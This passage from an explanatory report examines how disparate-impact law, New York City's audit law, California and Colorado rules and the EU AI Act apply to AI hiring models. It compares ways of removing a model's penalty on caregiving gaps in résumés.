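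The employer's best protection is to record why it made the change. Adding nine points restores equal treatment between people with and without gaps if it offsets a measured nine-point deduction, but it is a preference if there is no evidence of a deduction. Scoring everyone as if they had no gap gives the same result as a correctly measured offset and is easier to defend, because nobody receives points for belonging to a group. If the employer's evidence shows that the gap does not predict performance, it should give that as its reason.

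### Who would ask for the proof

The federal government is now unlikely to challenge a model over disparate impact. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces this to an April 2025 executive order that told the EEOC and other agencies to give such claims low priority. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the order makes it difficult for the EEOC to act against hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally, even though the agency had made such technology a focus.

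The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed in June 2026, and the EEOC has been withdrawing older policies since. It has rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that the agency voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records.

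The EEOC may also rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. It has sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and that the EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines.

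The government may also collect less of the data that reveals disparities. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) describes the EEOC's 2–1 vote in July to propose ending the annual workforce reports that larger employers have filed since 1966. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose an important tool for finding discrimination. The reports describe employees rather than applicants and do not cover caregiving gaps, so ending them would have little direct effect on the payroll applicant.

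The DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* adds that it binds only the EEOC. The opinion also does not address age claims, which make up a large part of *Mobley v. Workday*. If the Guidelines disappear, a court could still use the four-fifths calculation as a rough measure, but the employer and the applicant would have more to argue about.

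An employer therefore shouldn't stop measuring. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that statistics that once supported disparate impact claims may now serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. They could be used against an employer that ignored a penalty for mothers or one that set out to raise the number of women.

### Someone has audited the model

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares the selection rate for each sex and race category with the highest category's rate, and the results must be public. Gaebler and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, the law did not require employers to do anything if an audit revealed a disparity, and employers had complete discretion to decide whether the law covered them. Only 19 audits appeared in the first six months.

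So an employer could publish a ratio of 0.78 for the original model, change nothing and comply with this law. The employer would not have to compare caregivers with other applicants. An applicant could still use the published ratio in a lawsuit under Title VII or the city's human rights law.

California gives employers a reason to test well. Under the regulations it introduced in October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the defence. The quality, scope and date of the tests are also relevant, as are their results and the employer's response. Suppose the payroll employer deleted the gap and tested the new model only with pairs of résumés that differ in the gap. Its report would show no penalty, but the applicant could object that the test could not detect the 3.7 points that came back through the signal. A test with realistic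 signals, enough résumés and a narrow confidence interval would be much harder to challenge.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, presumes that an employer took reasonable care if it followed the required steps, including a yearly impact assessment. The attorney general can rebut the presumption, so completing the steps does not settle whether the model discriminates.

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and detect, prevent and reduce them. Ceccon and colleagues observe that the law leaves open how to do this. A developer might test only whether women are missing from the data, and never look for biased labels or proxies. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027. In the meantime, employers in the EU still have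 to obey the ordinary rules on direct and indirect discrimination.

### Which repairs could meet which standards

The table applies these standards to the main repairs in the running example, where recruiters penalised all gaps equally and the employer recorded every gap. Real data would rarely be this tidy, so the zeros are the best possible results. The third column shows women's pass rate divided by men's, and the fourth shows the penalty that the employer would still have to justify by the needs of the job. Any of these repairs could satisfy New York City's audit law, because the law accepts any result.

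| Repair | Gap hidden when scoring? | Four-fifths ratio | Penalty left to justify | Fairer alternative available? | Risk that the repair is disparate treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the gap | Yes | 0.91 | 3.7 points | Yes | Low |
| Erase the gap inside a linear model | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | Not here, but erasure can distort qualifications | Low |
| Train on pairs from everyone, with the original labels | No | 0.91 | 3.7 points | Yes | Low |
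| Train on pairs only from applicants without a gap | No | 1.00 | 0 | No | Low |
| Equalise women's and men's averages in training | No | 1.00 | 5.7 points in the earlier example with an irrelevant phrase | Yes | Disputed |
| Add 3.3 points for women | No | 1.00 | 10.4 points | Yes | High |
| Add 10.4 points for caregivers | No | 1.00 | 0 | No | Some, if the aim is to favour women |
| Train with the gap, then give everyone the same value for it | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | No | Low |
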